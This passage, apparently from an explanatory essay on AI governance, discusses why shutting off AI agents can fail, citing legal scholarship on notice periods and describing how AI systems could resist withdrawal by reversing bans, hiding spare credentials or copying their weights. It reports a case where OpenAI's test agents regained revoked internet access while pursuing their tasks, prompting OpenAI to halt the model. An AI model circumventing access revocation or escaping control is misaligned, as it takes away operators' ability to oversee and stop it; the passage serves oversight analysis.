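Dependence can delay withdrawal even when the AI system doesn't resist, as the Pentagon's slow change of supplier shows. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites the legal scholar Kolt, who observes that ending an agent may be impractical either because a lot of money depends on it or because the agent can resist. Where money is the obstacle, the paper suggests narrowing what the agent may do instead of revoking everything, with notice periods that both sides have agreed in advance. That would have helped DigiCert's customers. It would be dangerous with an agent that is already misbehaving, because the agent could make 3,840 requests during 16 minutes' notice.

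Some leaks require a system that acts against the withdrawal. It could reverse a ban, hide spare credentials in advance or copy its own weights to another computer. Reversing a ban needs no intelligence, since the testing tool on Amazon's cloud did it with a script, and a ban that the holder can't edit prevents this. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports that a model did any of these things to avoid being shut down. OpenAI attributes its agents' actions to attempts to solve their test problems, and Anthropic found no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own or trying to copy itself elsewhere. Both companies were judging their own products, though two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, also assessed the behaviour of OpenAI's models, and Anthropic was planning a review by METR.

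An agent that keeps working at its task can still have much the same effect as one that resists losing access. OpenAI's agents regained internet access after the revocation of 5 July, apparently because it still helped with the problems they were solving. If an operator closes one route but leaves the agent running with the same task, it will probably look for another. OpenAI closed the known route in early July and restarted the tests two days later. After the second alert, it kept this test switched off, stopped training and running the model, and moved the weights to restricted storage.
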